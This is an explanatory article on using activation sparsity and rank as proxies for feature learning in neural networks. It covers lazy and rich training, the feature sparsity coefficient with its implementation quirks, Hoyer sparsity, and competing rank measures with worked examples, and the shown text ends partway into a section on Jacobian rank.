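# Sparsity and rank of hidden activations as measures of feature learning in neural networks

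## What is feature learning, and why try to measure it by sparsity and rank?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the numbers a hidden layer produces for an input are its representation of that input. Before training, random weights determine these numbers. Feature learning is the change in the representation during training, as the network comes to respond to properties of the data that matter for its task. To check whether feature learning has happened, researchers often measure the sparsity and rank of a hidden layer. Sparsity is how few neurons respond to an input, and rank is the number of dimensions the layer's outputs occupy.

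### A small network and its activation matrix

A network small enough to draw shows most of what these terms mean. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, introduced the example, and Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reproduced it with 200 neurons in a single hidden layer. The input x is a point in the plane. Neuron j has two incoming weights, which form a vector wⱼ, and one outgoing weight aⱼ. It computes

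hⱼ(x) = max(0, wⱼ·x)

and the network adds up the results:

f(x) = (α/200) Σⱼ aⱼ hⱼ(x).

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron therefore responds to inputs on one side of a line through the origin and outputs zero on the other side. The multiplier α stays fixed during training. The network learns to copy a "teacher", a network of the same form with only three hidden neurons, so only three directions in the plane matter for this task.

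A hidden layer's activation matrix contains its outputs on N inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron. For a layer of 200 neurons, the matrix is N × 200. A deep network has one such matrix for each hidden layer.

Sparsity concerns the non-zero entries in each row. Rank concerns how far the columns repeat one another: if one column is always twice another, the two take up a single dimension between them. The singular value decomposition makes this exact by writing the matrix H as a sum of simple pieces,

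H = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece combines one pattern across inputs (uₖ) with one pattern across neurons (vₖ), and the non-negative singular value sₖ gives its size. Strictly, the rank is the number of non-zero singular values. In real networks hardly any singular value is exactly zero, so researchers count the large ones. Principal component analysis applies the same decomposition after subtracting each column's mean. The patterns vₖ are then the principal components, and component k accounts for a share sₖ²/(s₁² + s₂² + …) of the variance. Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) defined feature rank in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* as the smallest number of components that together account for 99% of the variance.

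### Lazy and rich training

Simon and colleagues trained the small network twice, changing only α. With α = 0.1, the incoming weights grew considerably and their directions clustered around the teacher's three directions. With α = 30, the weights barely changed, but the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, still fell. The first run is an example of rich training, in which the hidden features change substantially, and the second is an example of lazy training.

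It may seem odd that a network can learn without its weights going anywhere. The explanation starts from a first-order expansion. Collect all 600 weights in one vector θ, with initial value θ₀. Near θ₀,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output at x changes with each weight. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, though still a curved function of x. If the approximation holds until training stops, training amounts to linear regression on 600 quantities that were fixed at the start. Chizat and colleagues named this situation lazy training.

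The regression has a compact description, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out. For two inputs x and x′, the neural tangent kernel is the product of their gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ)·∇f(x′; θ).

It measures how far a correction at one input spills over to another. Suppose the network's output at x′ is too high by e. For squared error, a gradient step of size η moves the weights by −ηe∇f(x′; θ), and the output at x then moves by roughly −ηeK(x, x′). For the small ReLU network the kernel is

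K(x, x′) = (α/200)² Σⱼ [hⱼ(x)hⱼ(x′) + aⱼ²(x·x′)1ⱼ(x)1ⱼ(x′)],

where 1ⱼ(x) equals one if neuron j is active on x and zero otherwise. The first term multiplies two rows of the activation matrix together. The second depends on which neurons are active on both inputs. So if the activations and the outgoing weights stay put, the kernel does too, and the network goes on generalising from one input to another exactly as its random initial weights dictated.

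Jacot and colleagues proved that, with their scaling of the weights, the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. Each activation changes less as the width grows, but there are so many activations that these small changes still add up to a real change in the output.

Increasing the output multiplier α is a more convenient way to make training lazy than increasing the width. Suppose the outputs must change by about 1 to fit the data. The change in output is roughly α times the movement of the weights, so the weights need to move by only about 1/α. The error of the linear approximation is then of order α × (1/α)², or 1/α, so both the movement and the error vanish as α grows. Chizat and colleagues proved bounds of this form for networks whose output starts at zero. A large α would also magnify a random initial output, so Geiger, Spigler and colleagues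 (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, subtracted the initial output before multiplying by α.

Shrinking the targets has the same effect as enlarging the output. With squared error,

(1/α²)(αf(x) − y)² = (f(x) − y/α)²,

so a network with its output multiplied by α faces the same problem as an unscaled network with its targets divided by α. (The factor 1/α² in front changes the speed of training and not its solutions.) Small targets are within reach of small weight changes.

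Conventions differ between papers. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, divided the output by a number γ, so in their notation small values give lazy training and large values give rich training. They varied γ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ and could reach the lazy limit even with transformers, the architecture behind language models.

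The scale of the output does not by itself determine whether a network trains lazily. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) describes networks that train lazily despite small initial weights, because the weights of one layer are much larger than those of another. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, a tutorial on wide networks, reduced the choice of initial weights and learning rates to one degree of freedom, the size of the updates to the hidden representation. At finite width, behaviour changes smoothly as this size varies, so "lazy" and "rich" are better understood as two ends of a continuum. Lazy training also occurs outside toy problems. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model, meaning further training on a narrower task, stays close to the linear approximation.

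### Why loss and accuracy are not enough

Training loss can be a misleading measure of learning because it can stay flat while the representation changes. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers with large steps. The training loss leveled off, which they call loss stabilization, but the longer they kept the steps large, the better the final network did on new images. Atanasov and colleagues saw a related pattern at large γ, where the kernel was already aligning with the task during a long plateau in the loss.

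The loss can also fall while the features barely change, as in the run with α = 30. Training accuracy doesn't reliably show how much the features change either. In *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) divided the targets by 0.2, 2 and 20, which should make training progressively lazier. Training accuracy was 100% each time. Test accuracy was 92.7%, 92.4% and 88.3%, so even it barely changed between the first two settings, despite the tenfold difference in scale.

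A high test score doesn't show that a network learned features, because the score also depends on how well the initial features suit the task. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Chizat and colleagues listed a method built on fixed random features that reached 84.2% accuracy, against 89.7% for a widened VGG-11, a standard image network, with ordinary training. The same kind of network reached 61.7% in the lazy regime, so the performance of fixed features depends on which ones are used. Geiger and colleagues found that fully connected networks generally did better with lazy training, while convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 did better when their features changed. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) offers the natural explanation that adapting the representation helps most when the initial kernel fits the task poorly.

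### The idea behind the two proxies

The alternative is to look directly at the rank and sparsity of the hidden activations. In the teacher example, if training turned each of the 200 neurons to point exactly along one of the three teacher directions, every column of the activation matrix would be a multiple of one of three columns. The matrix would then have rank at most three, and no input would activate more than three distinct neurons, counting neurons that always fire together as one. With random weights, each neuron has an even chance of being active on any given input, so about 100 of the 200 respond. These neurons point in many directions, and lazy training leaves them that way.

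This is an idealisation, since the weights in the actual run clustered near the three directions but did not match them exactly. Using inputs in the plane also leaves feature rank little room to fall from four, because when inputs are spread evenly around a circle, four principal components hold 99.2% of the variance of any ReLU layer of this kind, trained or not.

In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025), lazily trained networks projected their inputs at random into a high-dimensional hidden space, while richly trained ones learned low-dimensional representations and ignored irrelevant inputs. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats task-specific, low-dimensional representations as the mark of the rich regime. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) gives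 theoretical support for the lazy side of this contrast, analysing a model in which lazy training barely changes the rate at which variance falls off from one component to the next.

Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues turned the idea into two measurements for tracking progress that the loss curve doesn't show. The first is the feature sparsity coefficient, the average fraction of distinct, non-zero activations in a layer. The second is the rank of the Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the gradients ∇f for different inputs. The Jacobian is different from the activation matrix, but the two overlap, because in the small network the derivatives with respect to the outgoing weights are the activations, up to a constant.

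A network that has isolated what matters for its task may need few neurons and few dimensions. Researchers who use sparsity and rank as proxies infer the reverse, that a network using few neurons and few dimensions has learned good features. That inference needs evidence, because the numbers can be low for other reasons. A neuron that is inactive on every input lowers the sparsity coefficient, and may lower the rank, without representing anything. Good features can also be numerous. A task that depends on a hundred independent properties of the input may need about a hundred dimensions, so a network that learned all of them would score poorly on rank. A single measurement also means little without the value at initialisation to compare it with.

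### Two meanings of "real feature learning"

How well sparsity and rank work as proxies for feature learning depends on what feature learning means. Simon and colleagues call its definition "much debated" and say everyone agrees only that the hidden activations for a given input must move away from their initial values.

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, separated two things that the phrase runs together. Feature-learning strength is how much the hidden representation changes in training, whether or not the change helps. Feature quality is how much the learned features improve performance on new data. To measure quality they compared the network with its own initial kernel:

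feature learning gap = test error of the kernel method − test error of the trained network,

with both using the same number of training examples. A positive gap means that the trained network beat what its starting features could do. A gap near zero doesn't make the network a poor one, since the starting features may have been good enough. Nam and colleagues draw much the same line between a "dynamics perspective" on feature learning and a "representation perspective", and both groups report that the two can come apart.

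Someone who asks whether a network is doing "real feature learning" may be asking whether its representation has changed or whether the change was useful. Atanasov and colleagues add to the confusion by using "feature learning strength" for γ, a setting the experimenter picks before training, whereas Göring and colleagues use "strength" for an outcome measured afterwards.

The word "feature" also has several meanings. Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues use it for the intermediate values that a block of layers produces, which is the sense closest to the activation matrix. Göring and colleagues list definitions of a feature as a gradient of the output, a direction in activation space, or an eigenfunction, which is one of the independent patterns over inputs that a kernel decomposes into.

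The sparsity and rank of a hidden layer depend only on its activations, not on test labels, so neither can directly measure the quality of feature learning. Linking them to quality requires experiments that also measure performance on new data. They are also only partial measures of the strength of feature learning, because a layer could replace all its features and still have the same number of active neurons and the same number of dimensions.

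## How is the feature sparsity coefficient calculated?

The feature sparsity coefficient is the average fraction of a layer's neurons that are active on an input, where neurons that respond almost identically count as one. Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced it in their paper on large step sizes. The calculation starts from the matrix H, which contains the activations of the layer's n neurons on N inputs.

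1. Run the training set through the network and record the layer's outputs in H.
2. For each pair of neurons j and k, compute Pearson's correlation coefficient across the inputs,

   r = Σᵢ(Hᵢⱼ − mⱼ)(Hᵢₖ − mₖ) / √[Σᵢ(Hᵢⱼ − mⱼ)² · Σᵢ(Hᵢₖ − mₖ)²],

   where mⱼ is the average output of neuron j. If r is at least 0.95, treat the two as one neuron.
3. Count the non-zero activations of the distinct neurons that remain, and divide by the number of entries in the matrix, N × n.

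A value of 100% means the layer is completely dense, and 0% means every activation is zero. The name is a little confusing because a lower coefficient means sparser features.

The calculation merges neurons because rich training made them cluster in the small network of the previous section. The clustered neurons keep firing, but many implement the same feature, which here means that they respond to the inputs in the same way. If the clustering were perfect and the inputs were spread evenly around a circle, the plain fraction of non-zero activations would stay at 50%. An average input would activate 1.5 of the three distinct neurons, so the coefficient would be 1.5/200, or 0.75%.

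The coefficient would start well below 50% in that network. Two ReLU neurons with two-dimensional inputs have a correlation above 0.95 whenever their weight vectors are within about 14° of each other, so at most about 25 of 200 random neurons can count as distinct. That puts the coefficient before training at about 6% or less. A low value can therefore simply mean that the inputs have few dimensions.

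### A worked example

Take four inputs and five ReLU neurons, A to E:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Eight of the 20 entries are non-zero, so the plain non-zero fraction is 40% and the activation sparsity is 60%. B is always twice A, so their correlation is 1. No other pair has a correlation near 1. The correlation is −0.74 for A and C, −0.25 for C and E, and −0.09 for A and E. Merging A and B leaves six non-zero activations.

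The published definition doesn't specify what to divide the six by. Keeping all five neurons in the denominator gives 6/20, or 30%. Dropping the merged neuron gives 6/16, or 37.5%, and dropping the dead neuron D as well gives 6/12, or 50%. The code that Andriushchenko and colleagues released with the paper keeps all five neurons, so it gives 30%.

This choice makes it risky to compare networks of different widths. Adding five neurons that never fire would cut the coefficient in the example from 30% to 15%. Replacing every neuron with two identical copies would have the same effect, although the layer would carry the same information. Following one network through training is safer because the denominator stays fixed, but neurons that stop firing still lower the coefficient.

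### Which neurons count as the same?

When two neurons' outputs have a correlation of 0.95, a linear function of one accounts for about 90% of the variance in the other. I know of no derivation of this particular value, and the code doesn't use it consistently.

The functions for small networks use a default threshold of 0.99 and scale each input's activations to unit length before correlating the neurons. In the worked example, this scaling changes the correlation between A and C from −0.74 to −0.88. Coefficients for small and deep networks are therefore on slightly different scales.

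The code also compares the absolute value of the correlation with the threshold, while the written definition uses the correlation itself. For example, a layer might have just two neurons and receive equally many cat and dog pictures. If one neuron outputs 1 on every cat and 0 on every dog, and the other does the reverse, their correlation is −1. The written definition counts them as two neurons, which gives a coefficient of 50%. The code deletes one of them and returns 25%.

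Another difficulty is that correlation isn't transitive. If neurons A and B correlate at 0.95, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 0.80. Whether all three belong together depends on the grouping rule. The code goes through the neurons in order and deletes each one that still has a close match among those remaining. If it reaches B first, it deletes B and keeps both A and C, but if it reaches A or C first, only one of the three survives. The code can reduce a long enough chain of close matches to a single neuron, even if the neurons at its two ends are uncorrelated.

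The coefficient can also depend on which neuron in a pair is kept, because correlation ignores a constant shift. For example, two neurons with outputs (10, 0, 0, 0) and (10, 1, 1, 1) have a correlation of exactly 1, but the first fires on a quarter of the inputs and the second on all of them. For a layer of these two neurons, the coefficient is 12.5% if the first is kept and 50% if the second is kept. The code keeps whichever comes later in the layer.

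The correlation r is undefined for neurons with constant output, because its formula divides by their variance, which is zero. The code removes neurons that are always zero before computing correlations, but it keeps neurons stuck at a positive value. Their undefined correlations never pass the threshold, so ten such neurons count as ten distinct features that are active on every input, even though they carry no information about the input.

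### Sampling, layers and the position of the ReLU

To reduce computation for deep networks, the code uses only 21 batches of 512 images, about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set, and at most 1,000 randomly chosen neurons per layer. Convolutional layers easily exceed that limit because the code treats every position in a filter's output as a separate neuron. For example, the first block of a standard ResNet-18 image classifier outputs 64 grids of 32 × 32 values, or 65,536 neurons. Correlating every pair would take about two billion comparisons.

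Sampling hides small groups of duplicates. Suppose the 65,536 neurons consisted of identical pairs. Merging every pair would halve the coefficient. In a sample of 1,000, however, a neuron's twin is present only about 1.5% of the time, so merging would lower the coefficient by less than 1% of its value. Large groups still show up: if 1% of the layer were copies of one neuron, about ten of them would land in the sample. For wide layers the coefficient is therefore close to the plain non-zero fraction unless the duplication is extensive. (The training script prints the merged value in its log but saves the plain fraction in its results file, so anyone reusing those files needs to know which number they have.)

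The coefficient describes one layer, and its value can depend on which layer is chosen. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured it in DenseNets, another type of image classifier, in the middle of the network and just before the final pooling step. The values were typically 10–20% with large steps and 50–60% with small ones. Coefficients from before and after pooling aren't comparable, because pooling averages each filter's output over all positions, and the average is zero only if every position is zero. If each of 16 positions were active 10% of the time, independently of the others, the pooled value would be non-zero 81% of the time. The increase is smaller for real images because their positions are correlated.

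The result also depends on whether activations are measured before or after a ReLU. Before a ReLU, almost no value is exactly zero, so counting non-zero values would give nearly 100% for any network. The deep-network code counts positive values instead. That gives the right count if a ReLU comes next, but one of the ResNet variants in the repository has a normalisation step between the block's output and the following ReLU, and normalisation can change which values are positive. The ReLU also changes the correlations between neurons. If two neurons receive exactly opposite inputs from a normal distribution centred on zero, their correlation is −1 before the ReLU and about −0.47 after it, so the code would merge them only if it used the values from before the ReLU.

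### Hoyer sparsity

Counting ignores how large the activations are. A widely used alternative takes size into account. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, defined the sparseness of a vector h with n entries as

Hoyer(h) = (√n − Σ|hⱼ| / √Σhⱼ²) / (√n − 1).

The score equals 1 when a single entry is non-zero and 0 when all entries have the same size, so here a higher number means a sparser vector. For input 1 in the worked example, the entries sum to 3 and the square root of the sum of their squares is √5, so the score is (√5 − 3/√5)/(√5 − 1), or 0.72. The other three inputs score 0.57, 1 and 0.72, for an average of 0.76.

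The measure has two well-known weaknesses, one of which is its response to small values. *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2026) criticises it as too sensitive to negligible but non-zero entries and proposes a version with adjustable exponents. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, one activation of 1 with zeros elsewhere scores 1. Raising the other 999 activations to 0.01 lowers the score to 0.69. Counting non-zero activations is much more sensitive to the same change, with the share of active neurons rising from 0.1% to 100%.

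The other weakness of Hoyer's measure is that repeating a whole vector changes its score. The vector (1, 0) scores 1, while (1, 0, 1, 0) scores 0.59. *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* (2016) reports that this is the only criterion the measure fails on a standard list for sparsity measures, and the paper treats it as inessential. I would give it more weight for neural networks, because the feature sparsity coefficient is meant to handle duplicated neurons. Duplication makes a layer look less sparse by Hoyer's measure and more sparse by the coefficient, but doesn't change the non-zero fraction.

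Multiplying all activations by a constant doesn't change Hoyer's score. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) notes this advantage but adds that the score arguably measures skewness rather than sparsity. The two can differ widely, as an experiment in Leon's *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) shows. Leon trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to multiply the first three of 40 inputs, each +1 or −1, and switched various brain-inspired mechanisms on and off. In one variant, about 137 neurons were active on an average input. If they had been equally active, the Hoyer score would have been about 0.65. It was 0.999, so nearly all the activity must have come from very few neurons.

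### Neurons per input and neurons per batch

An average over the whole activation matrix can't distinguish a few neurons that are often active from many that are rarely active. In one layer of 100 neurons, for example, ten might fire on every input while the other 90 never fire. In another, all 100 might fire, each on a different random tenth of the inputs. The fraction of non-zero activations is 10% in both layers. The feature sparsity coefficient is also 10% in both, provided that the ten active neurons in the first layer vary in strength independently of one another.

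Leon's results include a similar case. Two variants of the network had almost the same share of inactive entries, 86.3% and 86.2%, and both took 17 epochs on average to reach perfect test accuracy. But 83.3% of the neurons were dead in the first variant and 55.9% in the second. Dividing the share of active entries by the share of living neurons shows that living neurons fired on an average of about 82% of inputs in the first variant and about 31% in the second.

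Measuring the share of neurons that fire at least once in a batch shows the difference. In the worked example, an average input activates 40% of the neurons, while the batch of four inputs activates 80%, all but D. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, made this comparison in a six-layer language model with 32,768 ReLU neurons per layer. They counted the neurons active on a single token (a word or piece of a word), anywhere in a sequence of 512 tokens, and anywhere in a batch of 8,192 tokens.

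| Layer | Per token | Per sequence | Per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| Last | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% |

The two layers are similarly sparse on single tokens, but over a batch about 4,400 neurons are active in the first layer and about 31,300 in the last. A neuron that fires at least once in the batch does so on roughly 31% of tokens in the first layer and 3% in the last. During training, the share of neurons active in a batch fell in the first layer, from 97.0% in the first batch, and rose in the last layer, from 87.5%.

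The per-batch share also has a weakness, because a larger batch can only raise it. A neuron that is inactive for 8,192 tokens might activate for something rare, and early in training some inactive neurons do become active later. To test whether inactivity on a single batch was meaningful, Wild and Anderson took a batch 50,000 steps into a million-step run and forced every neuron that was inactive on it, about 30% of the total, to stay at zero for the rest of training. Accuracy was not statistically different from that of a normal run. When they disabled the same fraction of neurons at random, performance collapsed.

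## How is the rank of a hidden layer measured?

Researchers use at least five formulas for the rank of a hidden layer, and their results can be as far apart as 1 and 99 on the same activations. All five are computed from the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … of the activation matrix H. They differ mainly in how much weight they give the small singular values.

### Why exact rank is nearly useless

Suppose the 200 neurons of the small ReLU network had clustered perfectly, so that H had rank three. With 10,000 inputs and activations of typical size 1, the three non-zero singular values might each be around 800. Now suppose rounding adds an independent random error of about 0.001 to every entry. The other 197 singular values, which were zero, now lie between about 0.09 and 0.11. They are thousands of times smaller than the original three, but they raise the exact rank from 3 to 200. For real activations,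 the exact rank is usually close to the maximum for a matrix of that shape, whatever the network has learned.

Kritchman and Nadler (2008) describe the general problem as distinguishing small eigenvalues due to signal from large ones due to noise. The eigenvalues here are the squared singular values, up to a constant. They apply a statistical test to each eigenvalue in turn, whereas deep learning commonly uses simpler formulas.

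### Counting the large singular values

The simplest repair is to ignore everything below a cut-off ε. The thresholded rank is

rank_ε(H) = the number of singular values with sₖ ≥ ε.

A matrix whose columns have mean zero and whose singular values are 10, 5, 1 and 0.1 has an exact rank of 4 and, with ε = 0.5, a thresholded rank of 3. The thresholded rank depends on the scale of the activations. Dividing every activation by five gives singular values of 2, 1, 0.2 and 0.02, and the thresholded rank falls to 2 even though only the scale has changed. Singular values also grow roughly with the square root of the number of inputs, so a threshold that suits 1,000 inputs may be too low for 100,000.

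Andriushchenko and colleagues measured feature rank because a fixed cut-off is often hard to choose. After centring the columns of H, the feature rank is

the smallest k with (s₁² + … + sₖ²) / (s₁² + s₂² + …) ≥ 0.99.

In the example, the first component accounts for 100/126.01 of the variance, or 79.4%, and the first two account for 99.2%, so the feature rank is 2. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes the same quantity as the lowest rank of an approximation that reconstructs the matrix with an error below 1%. That error is squared, so the reconstruction can be off by up to 10% of the typical size of the variation.

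The srank uses the singular values without squaring them:

srank(H) = the smallest k with (s₁ + … + sₖ) / (s₁ + s₂ + …) ≥ 1 − δ.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set δ to 0.01 and applied the formula to the last hidden layer of networks that predict future reward. A low value there means the network maps many different situations into the same few dimensions. In the example, the first two singular values make up 93.2% of the total (15/16.1) and the first three make up 99.4%, so the srank is 3.

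### Averaging instead of counting

Any count with a cut-off can jump when the activations barely change. Raising the third singular value in the example from 1 to 1.2 lowers the share of the first two components to just below 99%, which raises the feature rank from 2 to 3. Two other formulas avoid such jumps because their values can be fractional.

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a quantity that an optimiser could reduce gradually, which is impossible with a whole number. They turned the singular values into shares that add up to one,

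pₖ = sₖ / (s₁ + s₂ + …),

and defined the effective rank as the exponential of their entropy:

erank(H) = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ).

Entropy measures how evenly the total is spread across the singular values. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the entropy is ln k and the effective rank is k. In the example, the shares are 0.621, 0.311, 0.062 and 0.006. Their entropy is 0.863, so the effective rank is e^0.863, or about 2.37. Increasing the third singular value from 1 to 1.2 raises the effective rank only to 2.42.

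Del Giudice (2020), in a tutorial for psychologists, explains a fractional dimension as the equivalent number of independent dimensions with equal variance. An example from Roy and Vetterli shows how effective rank differs from exact rank. Four variables of equal variance are arranged in a ring, with correlation ρ between neighbours and ρ² between opposite variables. The exact rank of their correlation matrix is 4 for every ρ between −1 and 1. The effective rank is 4 at ρ = 0 but only 1.49 at ρ = 0.9, because one direction then holds most of the variance.

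The participation ratio is another fractional count, and neuroscientists use it widely:

PR(H) = (s₁² + s₂² + …)² / (s₁⁴ + s₂⁴ + …).

The participation ratio also equals k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero. In the example it is 126.01²/10,626, or about 1.49. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, point out that adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the exact rank by one but hardly changes the participation ratio. They also cite a rule of thumb that keeping as many components as the participation ratio indicates typically explains 70–80% of the variance, so this formula and the 99% rule describe quite different parts of the spectrum.

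### Why ranks from different papers aren't comparable

The table adds a second spectrum, with one singular value of 100 and 99 singular values of 1. Both matrices have centred columns.

| Measure | 10, 5, 1, 0.1 | 100 and 99 ones |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 4 | 100 |
| Thresholded rank, ε = 0.5 | 3 | 100 |
| srank, δ = 0.01 | 3 | 99 |
| Effective rank | 2.37 | 19.7 |
| Feature rank, 99% | 2 | 1 |
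| Participation ratio | 1.49 | 1.02 |

The second matrix has a clearly higher effective rank than the first but a lower feature rank. Its 99 small singular values make up half of the sum of all its singular values but less than 1% of the sum of their squares, so the srank includes nearly all of the small values and the feature rank includes none.

Squaring also accounts for much of the gap between the effective rank and the participation ratio in the first column. The entropy formula gives 2.37 when applied to the singular values and 1.72 when applied to their squares. Someone can square the values by accident by computing the effective rank of the layer's covariance matrix instead of its activation matrix, because the singular values of the covariance matrix are the squares of the original ones, up to a constant.

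Papers use the same names for different measures, so a reader needs the formula to interpret a reported rank. Kumar and colleagues call srank the "effective rank", and so does *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies it to the second derivatives of the loss instead of to activations. In *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022), "srank" stands for stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, which would be 1.26 for the first matrix. "Feature rank" is ambiguous too, since one of the measures listed under that name in *No Representation, No Trust* has an absolute cut-off on the singular values.

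Comparisons over time within one study are safer. *No Representation, No Trust* tracked five rank measures and found that their values differed but their changes during training mostly agreed. Andriushchenko and colleagues likewise report that the trends in feature rank in their experiments depended little on the variance threshold. The table shows that such agreement isn't guaranteed, especially when one direction dominates.

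### Centring and dominant directions

Computing the feature rank includes centring the matrix, whereas the srank and the effective rank as originally defined use the uncentred matrix. Centring matters for ReLU layers because their outputs are never negative and so have positive averages.

In a layer of 1,000 independent ReLU neurons, each with a standard normal input, the squared mean of each neuron's output is 1/π, or about 32%, of its mean square. Without centring, a single direction therefore holds about 32% of the layer's total mean square, which caps the participation ratio at π², or about 9.9, however wide the layer is. For 1,000 neurons, the participation ratio is 9.8 before centring and 1,000 after. The effective rank is much less sensitive to centring in this example, at about 956 before and 1,000 after.

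Feature rank would be sensitive to a stronger offset. Suppose the direction with singular value 100 in the table's second matrix were a constant offset. The 99% rule would give 1 before the columns were centred and 99 afterwards. Chun and colleagues add that subtracting each neuron's average over inputs generally gives a different dimensionality from subtracting each input's average over neurons.

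Centring does not help if the activation along the dominant direction varies between inputs. A layer of 100 uncorrelated ReLU neurons with equal variance has a feature rank of 99. Multiplying one neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's function unchanged, but the singular values become those of the second matrix, up to a common factor. Rescaling this single neuron lowers the feature rank from 99 to 1 and the participation ratio from 100 to 1.02.

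### The number of inputs

A matrix with N rows and n columns has at most min(N, n) non-zero singular values. If someone records the activations of a layer of 4,096 neurons on 256 inputs, no rank measure can exceed 256, and centring each neuron's activations lowers that limit to 255.

The measured rank can be too low well before it reaches this ceiling. The participation ratio shows why. If every row hᵢ of H has length 1, and centring is left aside, it equals

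PR = N² / Σᵢⱼ (hᵢ·hⱼ)².

The sum in the denominator includes N terms that compare an input with itself, and each equals 1. The other N(N − 1) terms average 1/d, where d is the participation ratio for an unlimited number of inputs. Therefore

1/PR ≈ 1/N + 1/d.

For a layer with d = 100, this formula gives about 50 with 100 inputs, 91 with 1,000 and 99 with 10,000. Chun and colleagues derived a more general version that adds a 1/Q term when researchers record only a sample of Q neurons, as they must in a brain. They also remove most of the bias by leaving out the terms that use the same input or neuron twice.

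They also tried the correction on Llama 3, a language model, with up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected participation ratio was far too low. It still correctly rose towards the middle of the network and then fell, but missed some of the finer differences between layers.

Noise, by contrast, raises the measured rank. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes this problem for token representations averaged over a limited number of contexts. The averaging error adds roughly the same variance in every direction, and its size differed by a factor of 700 between training runs. In wide layers, even small errors can greatly increase the measured rank. Suppose 10 directions have variance 1 and the other 4,086 have none. Adding noise of variance 0.001 in all 4,096 directions raises the participation ratio from 10 to about 20. It raises the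 feature rank from 10 to more than 3,900, because the noise makes up 29% of the total variance and nearly all of it must be included to reach the 99% threshold.

Dividing a rank by its maximum possible value does not remove the effect of sample size. *MANEKKO* (Vaish, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) compared networks that encode three-dimensional medical scans by dividing the effective rank by min(N, C), where N is the number of scans and C is the width of the representation. The datasets had between 10 and 675 scans, and larger datasets received lower scores because the effective rank grows more slowly than min(N, C). To make the scores comparable, the researchers averaged each dataset's score over 100 draws of 10 scans.

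Their own encoder then scored 0.48, or about 4.8 dimensions out of a possible 10. The fix makes large ranks hard to tell apart, because it uses only ten scans. By the approximate formula above, a layer with a true participation ratio of 50 would measure 8.3 on ten inputs, and one with 500 would measure 9.8. The scores also need a baseline, because a randomly initialised encoder scored 0.52 on brain scans, close to the trained encoder's 0.57.

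When there are more inputs than dimensions, the rank cannot exceed the layer's width, so dividing by the width can make layers of different widths easier to compare. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the last block of two ordinarily trained vision transformers on 12,800 images. The feature rank was 680 in the smaller model (width 768) and 903 in the larger (width 1,024), which is between 88% and 89% of the width in both cases. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) also divides the effective rank by the width. This measure needs more tokens than dimensions. If the number of tokens N is smaller than the width n, the score cannot exceed N/n, and widening the model lowers that limit even if nothing else changes.

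The measured rank also depends on what counts as a row of the matrix. A transformer produces one vector for each image patch or token, and researchers can stack all of these, average them or keep only one per input. Vaish and colleagues kept one vector per scan. Unless the encoder is random, the vectors of adjacent patches are so similar that using them gives a low effective rank.

### Ranks of derivatives

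Two other kinds of rank in this literature describe derivatives instead of activations.

The Jacobian rank, which the study of large step sizes used, concerns the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters:

Jᵢₘ = ∂f(xᵢ)/∂θₘ.

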